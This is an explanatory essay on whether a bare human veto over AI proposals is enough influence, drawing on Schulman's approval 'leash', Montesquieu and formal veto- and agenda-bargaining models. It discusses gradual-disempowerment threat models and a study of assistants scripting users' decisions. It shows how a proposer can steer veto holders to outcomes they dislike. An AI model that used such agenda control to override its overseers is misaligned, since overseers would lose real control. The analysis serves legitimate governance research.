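# Veto power without the power to propose as a minimal form of human influence

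## What is a veto without the power to propose?

A veto is the power to stop a proposed decision from taking effect. Many people and bodies hold a veto over decisions they have no right to propose. A US president can veto a bill from Congress but cannot pass one, and voters in a referendum can reject a treaty that diplomats negotiated without them. Some writers on artificial intelligence now ask whether humanity might end up in that position, with machines making the proposals and people keeping the right to refuse.

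In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman (2023) gave one fairly concrete version of the idea. He assumed that work on the hardest technical problem had gone well and that the most powerful AI systems basically do what their makers intend. Even so, he expected AI to outperform people at basically all jobs, which would give firms a strong reason to hand over decisions and eventually let AI run whole companies. Militaries and governments might follow. He suggested a "leash" that would require the AI to ask a human for approval before taking any consequential action. Developers would build this limit into the model, and he called "leash" a slight misnomer because the model itself would enforce the limit.

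Approval here requires the human to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, so the AI might have to teach the person a good deal of background and even give a quiz to check their understanding. Somebody also has to define "consequential". Schulman's examples were a transaction of sufficiently high value and an act that significantly affects a person, such as firing someone. He thought this work could start at once, because an assistant that asks before it spends a user's money or shares a password is already useful against phishing.

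Schulman called the idea deeply flawed when he introduced it. Approval slows things down, so he expected a lot of pressure to get rid of it. He worried more that regulators, once involved, would come under pressure to stop AI systems from doing things the systems should be able to do. New York's subway trains still have conductors, he said, because the conductors' union lobbied for them. Every occupation could try the same, and much of the benefit of AI would then disappear. People might drop the veto or use it far too much, and both worries are about the useful work that a veto can delay or block.

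He did not discuss what the approval step leaves out. The humans in his scheme may well have set the AI's goals at the start, but at the moment of decision they can only answer a question that the AI has framed. At that point they lack directive power, the power to decide what shall be done. Directive power includes proposal power, the power to choose which options come up for decision, which political scientists also call agenda power. The proposer is the person, body or system that makes this choice. A veto holder may accept or refuse a proposal but cannot write one. If, on a standing basis, one side makes all the proposals and the other can only refuse or contest them, the two sides live under a veto-only arrangement.

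*Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) describes a simple model in which a proposer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to change an existing policy. If the receiver accepts, the offer becomes policy. If the receiver refuses and nobody can override the refusal, the policy goes back to a fixed fallback, called the reversion point. This is often the present state of affairs, but not always. Suppose an AI manager proposes new terms for a lease that runs out on Friday. If the veto holder refuses them, the old lease still expires and the firm loses its building. The worse the reversion point is for the veto holder, the more the proposer can get them to accept.

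### Montesquieu's distinction

Montesquieu gave the classic statement of the difference in Book 11 of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He distinguished the power of resolving (*faculté de statuer*), which is the right to ordain something by one's own authority or to amend what others have ordained, from the power of rejecting (*faculté d'empêcher*), which is the right to annul someone else's resolution. His example of the power of rejecting was that of the tribunes of Rome, the magistrates who protected the common people.

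Under this definition, amendment is part of the power of resolving, so a parliament that can rewrite a government's bills has more than a veto, even if it rarely drafts its own. Approval is part of the power of rejecting because, as Montesquieu wrote, someone who may reject may also approve, but the approval only declares that he does not intend to reject. Schulman's "approval" is therefore a veto, although the word sounds more active.

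*La doctrine publiciste française et la faculté d'empêcher* (2004) reconstructs a later debate among French constitutional lawyers over whether a veto holder takes part in making law. Raymond Carré de Malberg argued in 1920 that royal assent makes a king part of the legislature, whereas a veto is only a power of resistance, which implies that its holder is a stranger to lawmaking. Charles Eisenmann replied that assent and veto are the same power, since to approve a law is simply not to prevent it, and that Montesquieu plainly gives the executive a share in legislation through its power to reject laws. Eisenmann's is clearly the better reading of Montesquieu. A veto holder can share in deciding whether a law passes without helping to decide what it contains. Still, Carré de Malberg's description of the veto holder as a stranger to lawmaking fits some institutions well. In *The Tribunate*,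 a chapter of Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762), the guardian of the laws is a separate magistracy that forms no common body with the other powers.

Montesquieu wanted vetoes so that power would check power. He thought the monarch needed one because the legislature would otherwise soon strip him of his prerogatives, but that liberty would be lost if the monarch could also decide what the law should be. On taxation, he gave the hereditary nobles only a veto, because somebody might profit from corrupting them. Both veto holders also have other powers. The monarch commands the executive, and the nobles help to make the laws on other subjects. His reasoning therefore doesn't support the idea that a veto is enough for a party that has no other power.

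He also thought that the tribunes' veto reached too far because it stopped the execution of decisions as well as legislation. In his view this did "infinite mischief", since execution has natural limits and usually deals with immediate matters. He preferred to let a legislature examine afterwards how officials had carried out its laws. An AI system that makes a payment or dismisses a worker is executing in his sense, so his complaint about the tribunes applies to the leash. His complaint is also close to Schulman's own worry about delay.

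### How vetoes differ

The word "veto" covers powers of very different strength. They differ most obviously in how final a refusal is. A permanent member of the UN Security Council has an absolute veto, so its vote against a substantive resolution defeats it. The French constitution of 1791 gave the king a suspensive veto, which could only delay a law. He could refuse it twice, but a third legislature could then enact it without him, and he was legally deemed to have assented. A US president's veto can be overridden by a two-thirds vote in each house. In the model that Cameron and McCarty use, Congress can therefore pass a bill by satisfying either the president or the legislator whose vote completes the two-thirds majority.

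Vetoes also differ in who holds them. The president decides alone, while voters who must accept or reject a proposed budget hold their veto as a group. The effect of the voters' veto depends on turnout and the required majority.

Vetoes also differ in whether the holder can refuse part of a proposal or only the whole. Most US state governors can strike single items from a spending bill and sign the rest, while a legislature that receives a treaty must accept or reject the entire text. When a veto covers only whole proposals, the proposer can bundle several measures into one so that the veto holder must accept or refuse them together.

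The value of a veto also depends on when it can be used. A legislature that has to ratify a treaty can refuse before the treaty binds anyone, while a constitutional court strikes down a statute after it has passed, and sometimes after people have arranged their affairs around it. Undoing a decision is usually harder than preventing it, so a late veto can be worth little even when it has the same legal description as an early one.

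The last difference, whether silence counts as consent or refusal, is probably more than a technicality. The US constitution uses both rules. A bill that the president leaves unsigned for ten days becomes law if Congress is in session, but dies if Congress has adjourned in a way that prevents the bill's return. The choice of rule hardly matters for a handful of bills. If thousands of proposals arrive and few people read them, it decides most of the outcomes, because it determines whether unread proposals pass or fail.

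Schulman's leash is a strong veto by nearly all of these measures. The human can refuse individual actions before they happen, and the AI may not treat silence as approval. Schulman mentions no override. It is also about the slowest kind of veto, since the AI can't act until the human has read its request.

### Advice, ceremonial assent and the off switch

Several arrangements resemble a veto but give people something else. An adviser can make proposals but cannot block a decision, which is the reverse of a veto holder's position. AI assistants are formally advisers, and their users keep all the power to direct them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which presents itself as the first systematic large-scale study of disempowerment patterns in real conversations with AI assistants, shows how these roles can reverse in practice. It found assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions that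 depend on the user's values, and users who appeared to follow the scripts word for word. It also found users who treated the assistant as an authority figure. These users could still refuse or write the message themselves, but in these exchanges the assistant proposed and the user consented. The evidence concerns individuals, not institutions, and chat logs alone cannot confirm what users did afterwards.

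Ceremonial assent is harder to tell from a veto, because on paper the two are identical. British bills need royal assent, and no monarch has refused it since 1708. But an effective veto can also go unused. Cameron and McCarty show that if both sides know exactly what the other wants, the proposer never sends anything that would be vetoed. The difference is whether a refusal would stand. A British monarch who refused a bill today would set off a constitutional crisis and very likely lose it, whereas US presidents refuse bills routinely. A human approver whose employer would replace anyone who withheld approval is closer to the monarch than to the president.

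A veto stops one decision and leaves the proposer free to make another offer, whereas shutting a system down stops everything it does, including the parts that people want and may by then depend on. Because the reversion point is the loss of the whole service, an off switch is poorly suited to refusing a single bad contract. Having the switch also doesn't guarantee having a veto. An essay by GideonF on the online forum LessWrong lists ways humanity could permanently lose power even with AI systems it can shut down, and one of them is that a human veto is uncompetitive.

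### Why ask about a minimum?

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could slowly lose control of their societies without any AI system plotting to take it, which makes it pressing to ask what influence humans would have left. The paper holds that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human workers, taxpayers and participants. As AI becomes the more competitive choice in one role after another, institutions need people less and have less reason to look after them. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Losses in one area also spread to others, since firms that profit from replacing people can use their wealth to sway law and public opinion. The paper warns that the result could be effectively irreversible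 and could even end in human extinction, and says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it. Its argument rests on incentives rather than measurements, and its weakest claim may be that institutions serve people only because they need them.

If the argument is even partly right, formal rights such as votes and vetoes may outlast the economic power that once supported them. A veto is about the smallest such right that is still binding. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes human influence as the practical ability to shape objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. A veto alone lets people challenge decisions, but little else. The same paper counts disempowerment as permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of recovering their influence. A veto over further transfers of power could slow such a loss, but recovery would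 require someone to propose giving the power back, which a veto holder cannot do.

RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026) proposes to track this erosion by the size and membership of the smallest decisive coalitions. In social choice theory, a decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a matter. This is a sensible way to detect when humans drop out of decisions altogether. But when an AI proposes and a human must consent, the smallest decisive coalition contains both, so they look like equals by membership even though only the AI writes the proposal.

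A bare veto would be an acceptable form of human influence to retain only if it is stable, informed and worth keeping. It is stable if it survives the efforts of those whom refusals disadvantage, including competitors. It is informed if the holder knows enough about a proposal, and about what follows from refusing it, to tell a bad one from a good one. Whether it is worth keeping depends partly on what outcomes it secures and partly on whether people who can only refuse still govern themselves in any sense that matters to them.

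## How much can one veto holder gain when someone else writes every proposal?

The usual starting point for this question is the model of school budgets in Romer and Rosenthal's (1978) *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. An official, such as a school superintendent, wants the largest budget that voters will pass. The official proposes a figure and the voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending falls to a level that the law fixes in advance. Romer and Rosenthal compared this official to a monopolist. Nobody else can put a budget on the ballot, so the voters cannot hold out for the one they would like best.

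Their veto holder is an electorate, and voting adds complications. The version below has a single veto holder and follows Cameron and McCarty, who apply it to US presidents and Congress.

### A worked example

Suppose policies lie on a scale from 0 to 100. Each side has an ideal point, the outcome it would choose alone, and likes other outcomes less the further they lie from that point. The veto holder's ideal point is p = 40 and the proposer's is 90. The reversion point is q. The proposer makes one offer, b, and both sides know all these numbers.

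We can solve the model by starting with the last decision. The veto holder accepts b if it is at least as close to p as q is, or |b − p| ≤ |q − p|. When q is below p, the veto holder therefore accepts any offer from q up to 2p − q, the mirror image of q on the other side of p. The proposer knows this range and offers the point in it that it likes best. Since the proposer wants a high number, that point is 90 if the range includes 90, and 2p − q otherwise.

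With q = 20, the veto holder accepts anything from 20 to 60, so the proposer offers 60. That is 20 points above the veto holder's ideal, and the reversion point is 20 points below it, so the veto holder gains nothing by accepting. The model assumes that it accepts when indifferent, but an offer of 59.9 would give it a reason to. The outcome moves from 70 points away from the proposer's ideal to 30. With q = 0, the veto holder accepts anything up to 80, so the outcome is 80 and it again gains nothing over refusal. With q = 40, the veto holder already has what it wants and accepts no change.

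| Reversion point | Offers the veto holder accepts | Outcome | Its distance from 40 after refusing | Its distance from 40 in the outcome | Outcome if it could propose and the other side held the veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 to 60 | 60 (no change) | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 40 | only 40 | 40 (no change) | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 to 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 0 | 0 to 80 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| −30 | −30 to 110 | 90 | 70 | 50 | 40 |

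The last column shows the result when the two roles are swapped. If the reversion point q is 20 and the party at 40 writes the proposal, it offers 40. The other side, at 90, accepts because 40 is closer to its position than 20 is. The right to propose is therefore worth 20 points to the party at 40 when q = 20, and 40 points when q = 0.

The veto still helps its holder. Without it, the proposer would choose 90, which is 50 points from the veto holder's ideal. The veto cuts that distance to 20 when q = 20, but only to 40 when q = 0. It protects its holder more when the result of a refusal is closer to the holder's ideal.

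In one row of the table, the veto holder ends up better off than under refusal. The reversion point in that row is −30, which stands for something worse than anything on the scale, such as the closure of the schools. The veto holder would accept offers up to 110, but the proposer wants only 90, so the veto holder ends up 50 points from its ideal instead of 70. This happens whenever q is below −10, the point at which 2p − q reaches 90. But the veto has no effect here, since the proposer would have chosen 90 without it. In the simple model, a veto either has no effect or leaves its holder as well off as a refusal would. A proposer who always wants more, like Romer and Rosenthal's official, never leaves the veto holder better off than a refusal would.

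The row for q = 60 shows a different weakness. The veto holder would like to go down to 40, but the proposer wants to go up, so nothing moves. A veto can keep a policy from getting worse, and its holder may be stuck for good with a policy it dislikes. (The right to propose would not help here either, because the other side would veto any cut.)

Romer and Rosenthal concluded that voters may do better if the official can impose some taxes without asking them, a result they called "seemingly perverse and paradoxical". In the example, suppose the law now lets the proposer set policy at 20 without consent, where a refusal used to leave it at 0. The veto covers less than before, yet the outcome falls from 80 to 60, because the proposer can no longer threaten the veto holder with 0. Anyone designing a veto should probably worry about the reversion point at least as much as about how many decisions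 the veto covers.

### Vetoes that nobody uses

Cameron and McCarty conclude that counting vetoes gives an observer no information about how strong the veto is, because a fully informed proposer never makes an offer that the veto holder would refuse. The veto holder approves every proposal both when q = 20, where the veto moves policy from 90 to 60, and when q = −30, where it changes nothing. To tell these cases apart, an observer has to know what the proposer would have done without the veto, which is much harder to find out than how often the veto was used.

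In 2002 the political scientist David Primo showed that a veto holder cannot get a better offer by refusing 60 and waiting when both sides have full information. In his version, which Cameron and McCarty summarise, the proposer may make a new offer after each refusal. The reversion point applies until an offer is accepted, and an accepted offer lasts for all remaining rounds.

The reasoning again works backward from the final round, where the veto holder accepts 60, as before. One round earlier, a refusal leaves it 20 points from its ideal in both rounds. If it values the next round at a fraction δ of the present one, its total loss is 20(1 + δ). If it accepts an offer b, its loss is |b − 40| in each round, for a total of |b − 40|(1 + δ). The factor (1 + δ) cancels, so the veto holder accepts exactly the same offers as in the final round and the proposer again offers 60. The same reasoning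 applies to any number of rounds. Primo also extended the result to bargaining without a last round, for almost any degree of patience on either side. Holding out fails because the veto holder would gain nothing by waiting, and the proposer knows it. Primo inferred that term limits may not weaken a president's veto very much.

### What the proposer does not know

US presidents do veto bills, so something in the full-information model must be wrong. Cameron and McCarty drop the assumption that the proposer knows the veto holder's ideal point. Suppose the reversion point is still 20 and the proposer's ideal point is still 90, but the veto holder's ideal point could be either 40 or 30. A veto holder at 40 accepts offers up to 60, while one at 30 accepts offers only up to 40. The proposer can offer 40, which passes in both cases, or offer 60 and risk a veto that leaves policy at 20. Offering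 60 is better for the proposer on average if the probability that the veto holder is at 30 is below (40 − 30)/(40 − 20), or one half.

If the proposer plays it safe, a veto holder whose ideal point is 40 gets 40, although it would have accepted 60. Unlike in the earlier cases, the holder does better than it would by refusing. This gain comes entirely from the proposer's ignorance of the holder's preferences and disappears once the proposer learns them. Vetoes in this model result from the proposer's mistakes, and they become more likely as the expected distance between the two sides grows.

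A veto holder therefore has good reason to seem stricter than it is. Steven Matthews modelled veto threats in 1989 as statements that carry no penalty and bind nobody. A veto holder at 40 would willingly claim to be at 30, so the proposer cannot believe such a precise claim. In Cameron and McCarty's account, only a less precise message can be credible. Veto holders who are content with the proposer's ideal point say so, and all the others make the same threat. The threat still helps them because the proposer can rule out the type that is easiest to satisfy and is more likely to make the lower offer. Some of these threats are bluffs. A veto holder at 60 would accept 90 rather than keep the alternative of 20, but it prefers an offer of 40 and may make a threat to get it.

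A veto can be more convincing than a threat because the veto holder gives something up by refusing. In Charles Cameron's model of repeated bargaining, some presidents veto a bill they prefer to the policy that would apply if no bill passed, so that Congress will think they are harder to satisfy and send a better one. Nolan McCarty found a similar incentive across different issues. A president who vetoes early in his term can gain from it on later bills, so Congress should give him more at the start and less as the term runs out.

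Primo's result no longer holds once the proposer is uncertain, but it is not obvious who benefits from repeated offers. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) studies the case in which the proposer can keep making offers for as long as it likes and both sides are patient. With the paper's scale multiplied by 100, the reversion point is 0 and the proposer's ideal is 100. Suppose the veto holder's ideal is either 40 or 70. At 40 it accepts at most 80, while at 70 it would accept even 100.

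The proposer might try 100 first and come down to 80 after a refusal. But a patient veto holder at 70 prefers 80 to 100, foresees the reduction and refuses. The proposer then does no better than if it had offered 80 to both types. Ronald Coase described this problem for a monopolist, who cannot keep the price high because customers wait for the discount.

Ali and colleagues found a way round this, which they call leapfrogging. The proposer first offers just below 40. A veto holder at 40 accepts at once because the offer is almost its ideal. A veto holder at 70 refuses because the offer is slightly farther from its ideal than 100 is. The proposer then knows it faces the type at 70, so it has no reason to offer less than 100, and the veto holder accepts. The proposer prefers this plan to a certain 80 if it thinks the type at 70 is more than two-thirds likely. The veto holder at 40 also does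 well, while the one at 70 would have preferred 80.

Under conditions that Ali and colleagues specify in their general model, the proposer can do about as well as if it could commit in advance to a whole series of offers. But the model often has another equilibrium, in which the proposer gives way quickly and the veto holder gets close to its ideal point unless that point is extreme. Ali and colleagues suggest that norms determine which equilibrium occurs. That seems fair, but it means the theory alone cannot predict whether a veto holder should welcome a second offer.

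### Adding a little proposal power

All these results assume that the veto holder can never propose. McCarty (2000), in *Proposal rights, veto rights, and political bargaining*, modeled bargainers who can hold the two rights in almost any combination. He found that the rights interact, so studying either one alone makes it easy to misjudge its effect.

Kalandrakis (2004), in *Proposal Rights and Political Power*, studied committees that divide a fixed sum, with a randomly chosen proposer in each round. He showed that, under any voting rule, the right proposal probabilities can produce any division. In one of his examples, a member whose consent is both necessary and sufficient expects only one-ninth of the sum, while the other two members, whose votes never matter, expect four-ninths each. The powerful voter proposes only one time in 36. When the others propose, they need to offer it only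 what waiting is worth to it, which is three-quarters of its one-ninth. Kalandrakis chose the numbers to make the point, and the result also depends on nobody receiving anything until the committee agrees. He also showed by example that, with fixed proposal rights, changing the voting rule cannot in general produce every division.

*Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power* (Nunnari 2018) studies a veto holder who can also propose. Three members, each equally likely to propose, repeatedly divide a fixed sum. A proposal needs the veto holder's vote and one other. Each agreement stays in place if the next round's proposal fails, whereas in Primo's model an agreement ends the bargaining.

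Suppose first that nobody cares about the future, and that the veto player holds 20 per cent, a second member 50 and a third 30. When the veto player proposes, it leaves the third member with 30 and takes the second member's 50, which brings its own share to 70. The next time it proposes, it takes the third member's 30 with the support of the second, who has nothing left to lose. When somebody else proposes, it vetoes any cut to its share. Its share therefore never falls, and two of its own proposals are enough to bring it to 100 per cent.

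Patient members resist and demand more for their votes, because they understand that a richer veto player will be harder to bargain with later. Once one of the two members without a veto has nothing, the veto player must give that member δ/(3 − 2δ) times what the other one holds to win its vote, where δ is again the weight that members put on the next round. For δ = 0.75, that is half of the other member's share. If the veto player holds 40 per cent and another member 60, the veto player gives the member with nothing 30 for its vote and rises to 70. Its next proposals bring it to 85 and then to 92.5, and its share keeps getting closer to 100 without ever reaching it.

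As long as the veto player has some chance of proposing, a smaller chance slows this process down but doesn't change where it ends. If the chance is zero, the other members offer the veto player its existing share every time, so it never gets more. (Nunnari proves both results for equilibria that meet certain conditions of continuity and consistency.) A party that has only a veto therefore can't lose its share, but the others divide and redivide everything else without it. Because the sum is fixed, the model doesn't show who would get the gains if there were more to divide.

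The result depends on the veto player needing only one of the other two members' votes, which lets it play them off against each other. If it needed both votes, each member would in effect have a veto too and could refuse to lose anything. Nunnari also notes that Diermeier and colleagues reached a milder conclusion for goods that come in indivisible units, where the two members without a veto can protect each other.

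He tested the theory with 96 students at the University of California, San Diego. In each round, committees of three divided 60 tokens, worth two dollars. The computer drew the first reversion point at random. All three members wrote a proposal, the computer picked one, and the committee voted on it. A die roll decided whether the game continued. The probability of continuing was 0.75 in half of the sessions and 0.5 in the others, to represent more and less patient members.

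The veto player's average share rose over the rounds, faster in the less patient committees. Once it held at least two-thirds of the tokens, it kept at least that share in 97 or 98 per cent of the following rounds. But divisions that gave all three members a substantial share lasted much longer than the theory predicts, surviving 80 per cent of the time in the patient committees and 55 per cent in the less patient ones. The experiment supports the upward ratchet, but gives weaker support to the claim that the veto player always ends up with nearly everything. The veto player could propose in every session, so the contrast with a bare veto rests on theory alone.

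### Evidence from school budgets and Congress

Romer and Rosenthal proposed to test their model in Oregon, where reversion points were set almost as an experimenter would set them. A school district could spend up to a statutory amount without a vote, and this was the reversion point if voters rejected a larger budget. The amount depended on the district's expenditure in 1916 and grew by 6 per cent a year. It varied widely between districts and had nothing to do with current spending, so two districts with similar voters could face very different consequences if a budget failed. The model implies that when the reversion point is below the level of spending that voters want, a lower reversion point should lead to a higher approved budget.

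Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, reported that in the first estimates, statistical models of spending that took the reversion point into account did significantly better than standard models, which assumed that the median voter gets the budget he wants. The threat of reversion was particularly strong where the reversion point was too low to keep the schools open. In some districts, failed votes had actually closed the schools for several months.

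Voters often used the veto, contrary to the prediction that nobody ever would. Of 111 districts that held budget votes in 1971, only 69 passed a budget at the first attempt. Another 25 passed one at the second, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth. The officials evidently didn't know exactly what voters would accept or who would turn out. Some of the failures may have been deliberate, because an official who is unsure about turnout can reasonably start high and come down. Ladha and colleagues looked for signs that officials learned from a lost vote how much to ask for next and found none. Voters also seemed to overlook much of the state aid that their schools received, so they overestimated how much a failed budget would hurt, and officials benefited.

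Oregon later changed the reversion point. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed a district at least its previous year's spending, unadjusted for inflation, if voters rejected the new budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by pointing to what would happen if voters refused. This is probably the most useful evidence here, because voters had the same right to refuse before and after the change, but the safety net made that right more valuable by making refusal less painful.

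Some proposers ask for less than the model assumes. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992) examined 544 school districts in New York in the 1975–76 school year. Large districts behaved more like budget maximisers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted.

Presidents' vetoes and veto threats are much easier to observe and count than the policies that result, but some studies have looked at policy. Cameron and McCarty review one by Kiewiet and McCubbins, who found that the veto gives presidents strong influence over federal spending when they want to cut it and much less when they want to raise it, as the model implies. Cameron's data on veto threats from Truman to Clinton fit Matthews's model well, and McCarty found that Congress accommodates presidents less as their terms go on, but only when the other party controls it. Cameron and McCarty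 judge that the careful tests repeatedly support the models, but much of the work they review is their own, so their verdict deserves some caution.

A rival explanation, from Groseclose and McCarty, is that Congress sometimes sends a bill in order to have it vetoed, so that the president looks extreme to voters. Presidents' approval ratings do fall after vetoes, as this account predicts. John Gilmour found in newspaper coverage that reporters had predicted most vetoes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that vetoes are mistakes. So a high number of vetoes, like a low one, may be a poor guide to the veto holder's strength.

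Laboratory evidence suggests that the simple model is somewhat too pessimistic about veto holders. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. In theory the second person should accept almost any offer, but people sometimes refuse stingy ones, and proposers usually offer more than the theory predicts. Researchers still disagreed about the reasons when Cameron and McCarty wrote in 2004, and the game has nothing like a moving reversion point. But a veto holder can expect a better offer than 60 if the proposer knows that they would rather lose something than accept a bad deal.

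## What changes when the veto belongs to a group that votes?

"The people can refuse" usually means that a majority of them can. This is weaker than a veto each person holds separately, because a voter who dislikes a proposal cannot stop it alone, and a proposer who loses one vote can try to win another. The model with a single veto holder leaves out this difference. The omission matters little when policies lie on one scale, because the voter in the middle then decides, and the proposer has to satisfy her much as it would a lone veto holder. It matters more when a proposal covers several issues, because there is then usually no voter in the middle.

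*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four policies and three voters, who rank the policies as follows.

| Voter | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | w | x | y |
| 2 | x | y | z | w |
| 3 | y | z | w | x |

When the group votes on two policies at a time, y beats z (with voters 2 and 3), x beats y (with voters 1 and 2), and w beats x (with voters 1 and 3). But all three voters prefer z to w, so the majority's preferences form a loop, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent. Political scientists call this a majority cycle.

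Suppose z is the reversion point and the proposer, who has no vote, prefers w, x, y and z in that order. It can put y to a vote against z, then x against y, then w against x. Voters who compare only the two policies in front of them will pass all three proposals and end up with w, although every one of them prefers z to w.

In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) concluded that a proposer facing short-sighted voters can reach any outcome it wants by putting proposals in the right order. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) proved that majority-vote cycles normally include almost every policy when several issues are at stake. A chain of majority votes can then lead from nearly any policy to nearly any other, even to one that everybody likes less than some alternative.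 The proof assumes little more than that no two people have the same preferences, even over small changes.

Such a chain may have to be very long. Feld, Grofman and Miller showed in *Limits on Agenda Control* that a proposer can move policy towards the centre of the voters' positions much more easily than away from it. They expected plausible agendas to end near the centre.

### Voters who look ahead

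Voters might also see where the sequence leads and refuse the first step. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that this foresight restrains a proposer who has to fix its list of proposals in advance. In the example, the best such a proposer can get is x, by announcing that it will propose x and then y. A majority prefers z to x, but the voters know that if they refuse x, the next vote will be between y and z, and y will win. They are in effect choosing between x and y, so x passes.

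The one change Ali, Bernheim and colleagues made is that the proposer chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote and cannot make promises about later proposals. A proposal that passes becomes the new reversion point, and whatever stands after the final vote takes effect. With three rounds, the proposer gets w even though every voter looks ahead perfectly.

As before, the reasoning works backward from the last round, the third, in which the proposer offers its favourite among the policies that can beat the reversion point. A round that starts at z therefore ends at y, one that starts at y ends at x, and one that starts at x ends at w.

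Suppose that in the second round the reversion point is still z and the proposer offers y. If y passes, the last round will turn it into x, and if y fails, the last round will turn z into y. So the voters are choosing between x and y, and voters 1 and 2 pass the proposal to get x. Suppose instead that the second round starts at y and the proposer offers x. Passing it leads to w and refusing it leads to x, so voters 1 and 3 pass it.

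In the first round, the proposer offers y against z. Passing y leads to w, and rejecting it leads to x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they vote yes. For the same reason, they vote for x in the second round and for w in the third.

Nobody has made a mistake, because refusal at any of the three votes would have led to x, which is voter 3's last choice and which voter 1 likes less than w. Both voters would have preferred z, but keeping z was never one of the two possible results.

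### Giving one voter a veto

Suppose a proposal now needs voter 1's consent as well as a majority. She ranks z first, so she refuses any proposal that would lead away from it, and z stays. The method of Ali, Bernheim and colleagues works for any rule about whose consent a proposal needs, and it gives these results for the same three voters.

| Consent needed to pass a proposal | Outcome after three rounds |
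|---|---|
| Any two voters | w |
| Voter 1 and at least one other | z |
| Voter 2 and at least one other | x |
| Voter 3 and at least one other | y |
| All three voters | z |

When only one voter in this example holds an individual veto, she gets her first choice. That is partly luck, since the proposer prefers x and y to z and is glad to move there. But the first two rows differ only in whether voter 1 can refuse alone, and that difference moves her from her second choice to her first. Her veto also helps the other two voters, because they too prefer z to w.

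Individual vetoes also have a drawback. Voters 2 and 3 and the proposer would all like to replace z with y, but voter 1 can block the change for good. If voter 2 holds the veto, the outcome is x, which both of the other voters like less than w. If each person in an electorate of millions had a veto, hardly anything would pass.

### When the proposer gets everything

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the proposer obtains its favourite policy from any starting point if and only if the problem is "manipulable". A problem is manipulable if, for every policy other than the proposer's favourite, there is another that both the proposer and a majority strictly prefer. The example meets this condition because the proposer and a majority support each move, from z to y, from y to x and from x to w. If a majority preferred x to w, the proposer would get stuck at x. With a finite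 number of policies, one round fewer than that number is always enough.

The condition usually fails when policies vary along a single scale. If a policy lies between the proposer's ideal point and the middle voter's, the proposer cannot improve on it, because a majority would oppose moving it closer to the proposer's ideal. With three or more issues, the condition almost always holds, at least when people judge policies by their distance from an ideal point.

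The argument for three issues is geometric. At any policy other than the proposer's favourite, the directions of small change that the proposer hardly cares about form a plane. For almost any arrangement of ideal points, some majority would like to move a little way across that plane, and the move leaves the proposer almost no worse off. The proposer can then tilt the change slightly towards its own ideal point. If the tilt is small enough, the majority still gains and so does the proposer.

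This works even if the voters nearly agree with each other and the proposer wants something far from what they want. It also gives the proposer a reason to add issues. If a dispute concerns only one or two issues, adding a third can let the proposer manipulate the outcome, even if the third is already settled exactly as the proposer wants.

Money has the same effect under a much wider range of voting rules. Suppose three voters have $10 each, the proposer has nothing, and any two votes pass a proposal. Assume that a voter who is indifferent votes yes. The proposer can take one voter's $10 with the votes of the other two. It can then take a second voter's money with the votes of the third voter and the first, who has nothing left to lose. In the third and final round, it takes the rest. The voters can foresee this, but refusing the first proposal would save only one voter's money, because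 the proposer would still have two rounds left. The other two voters end with nothing either way, so they have no reason to refuse.

Until the proposer has everything it wants, either there is some waste it can turn to everyone's benefit or some voter still has something to lose. In the second case, the proposer can take part of what that voter has and share it among itself and all the other voters. Everyone except the loser gains, so the method works under any rule that gives no voter a veto, however large the required majority. A larger majority only slows the proposer down. Three rounds are enough for any requirement up to two-thirds. With 99 voters, 11 rounds are enough if 90 have to agree, and 99 rounds are enough if 98 have to agree.

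If one of the three voters in the money example held a veto, she would keep her $10 and the other two would lose theirs. If all three held one, they would all keep their money. So requiring everyone's consent protects people in a way that requiring nearly everyone's does not.

The theorem relies on the strong assumptions that voters know each other's preferences, correctly work out what will happen in every later round and never make deals. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues point to evidence that chairs of congressional committees have disproportionate influence on policy, and that interest groups give more money to legislators with procedural authority. This evidence fits the theory but is far too weak to show that anyone gets everything they want.

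### Deadlines and second thoughts

The result also depends on everyone knowing which round is the last. In *Bargaining over an Endogenous Agenda*, Anesi and Seidmann (2011) studied bargaining that continues until nobody can or will change the policy. Under such a rule, the proposer in the four-policy example gets only y. If the voters accepted x, the proposer would then propose w, and a majority would accept it. A move from y to x would therefore end at w, so voters 2 and 3 reject it. With a deadline, x can be the final result, and that prospect made voters 1 and 3 give in.

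*Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* (Diermeier and Fong, 2010) finds that open-ended bargaining can lead voters to protect each other. In its example, three members divide ten dollars in whole dollars. The first member makes all the proposals and also votes. If no proposal passes, the members get 3, 3 and 4 dollars. If there is only one vote, the proposer offers 7, 3 and 0, and the second member accepts because she loses nothing.

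If the proposer will probably be able to reopen the matter, the second member should refuse a split that leaves the third with nothing, because the third would have no reason to oppose a later proposal that gave the proposer all ten dollars. The second member can keep her own 3 dollars only if the third also has something to lose, so the proposer gets 4 dollars and the other two get 3 each. The right to reopen decisions leaves the proposer worse off, and it would prefer to give that right up.

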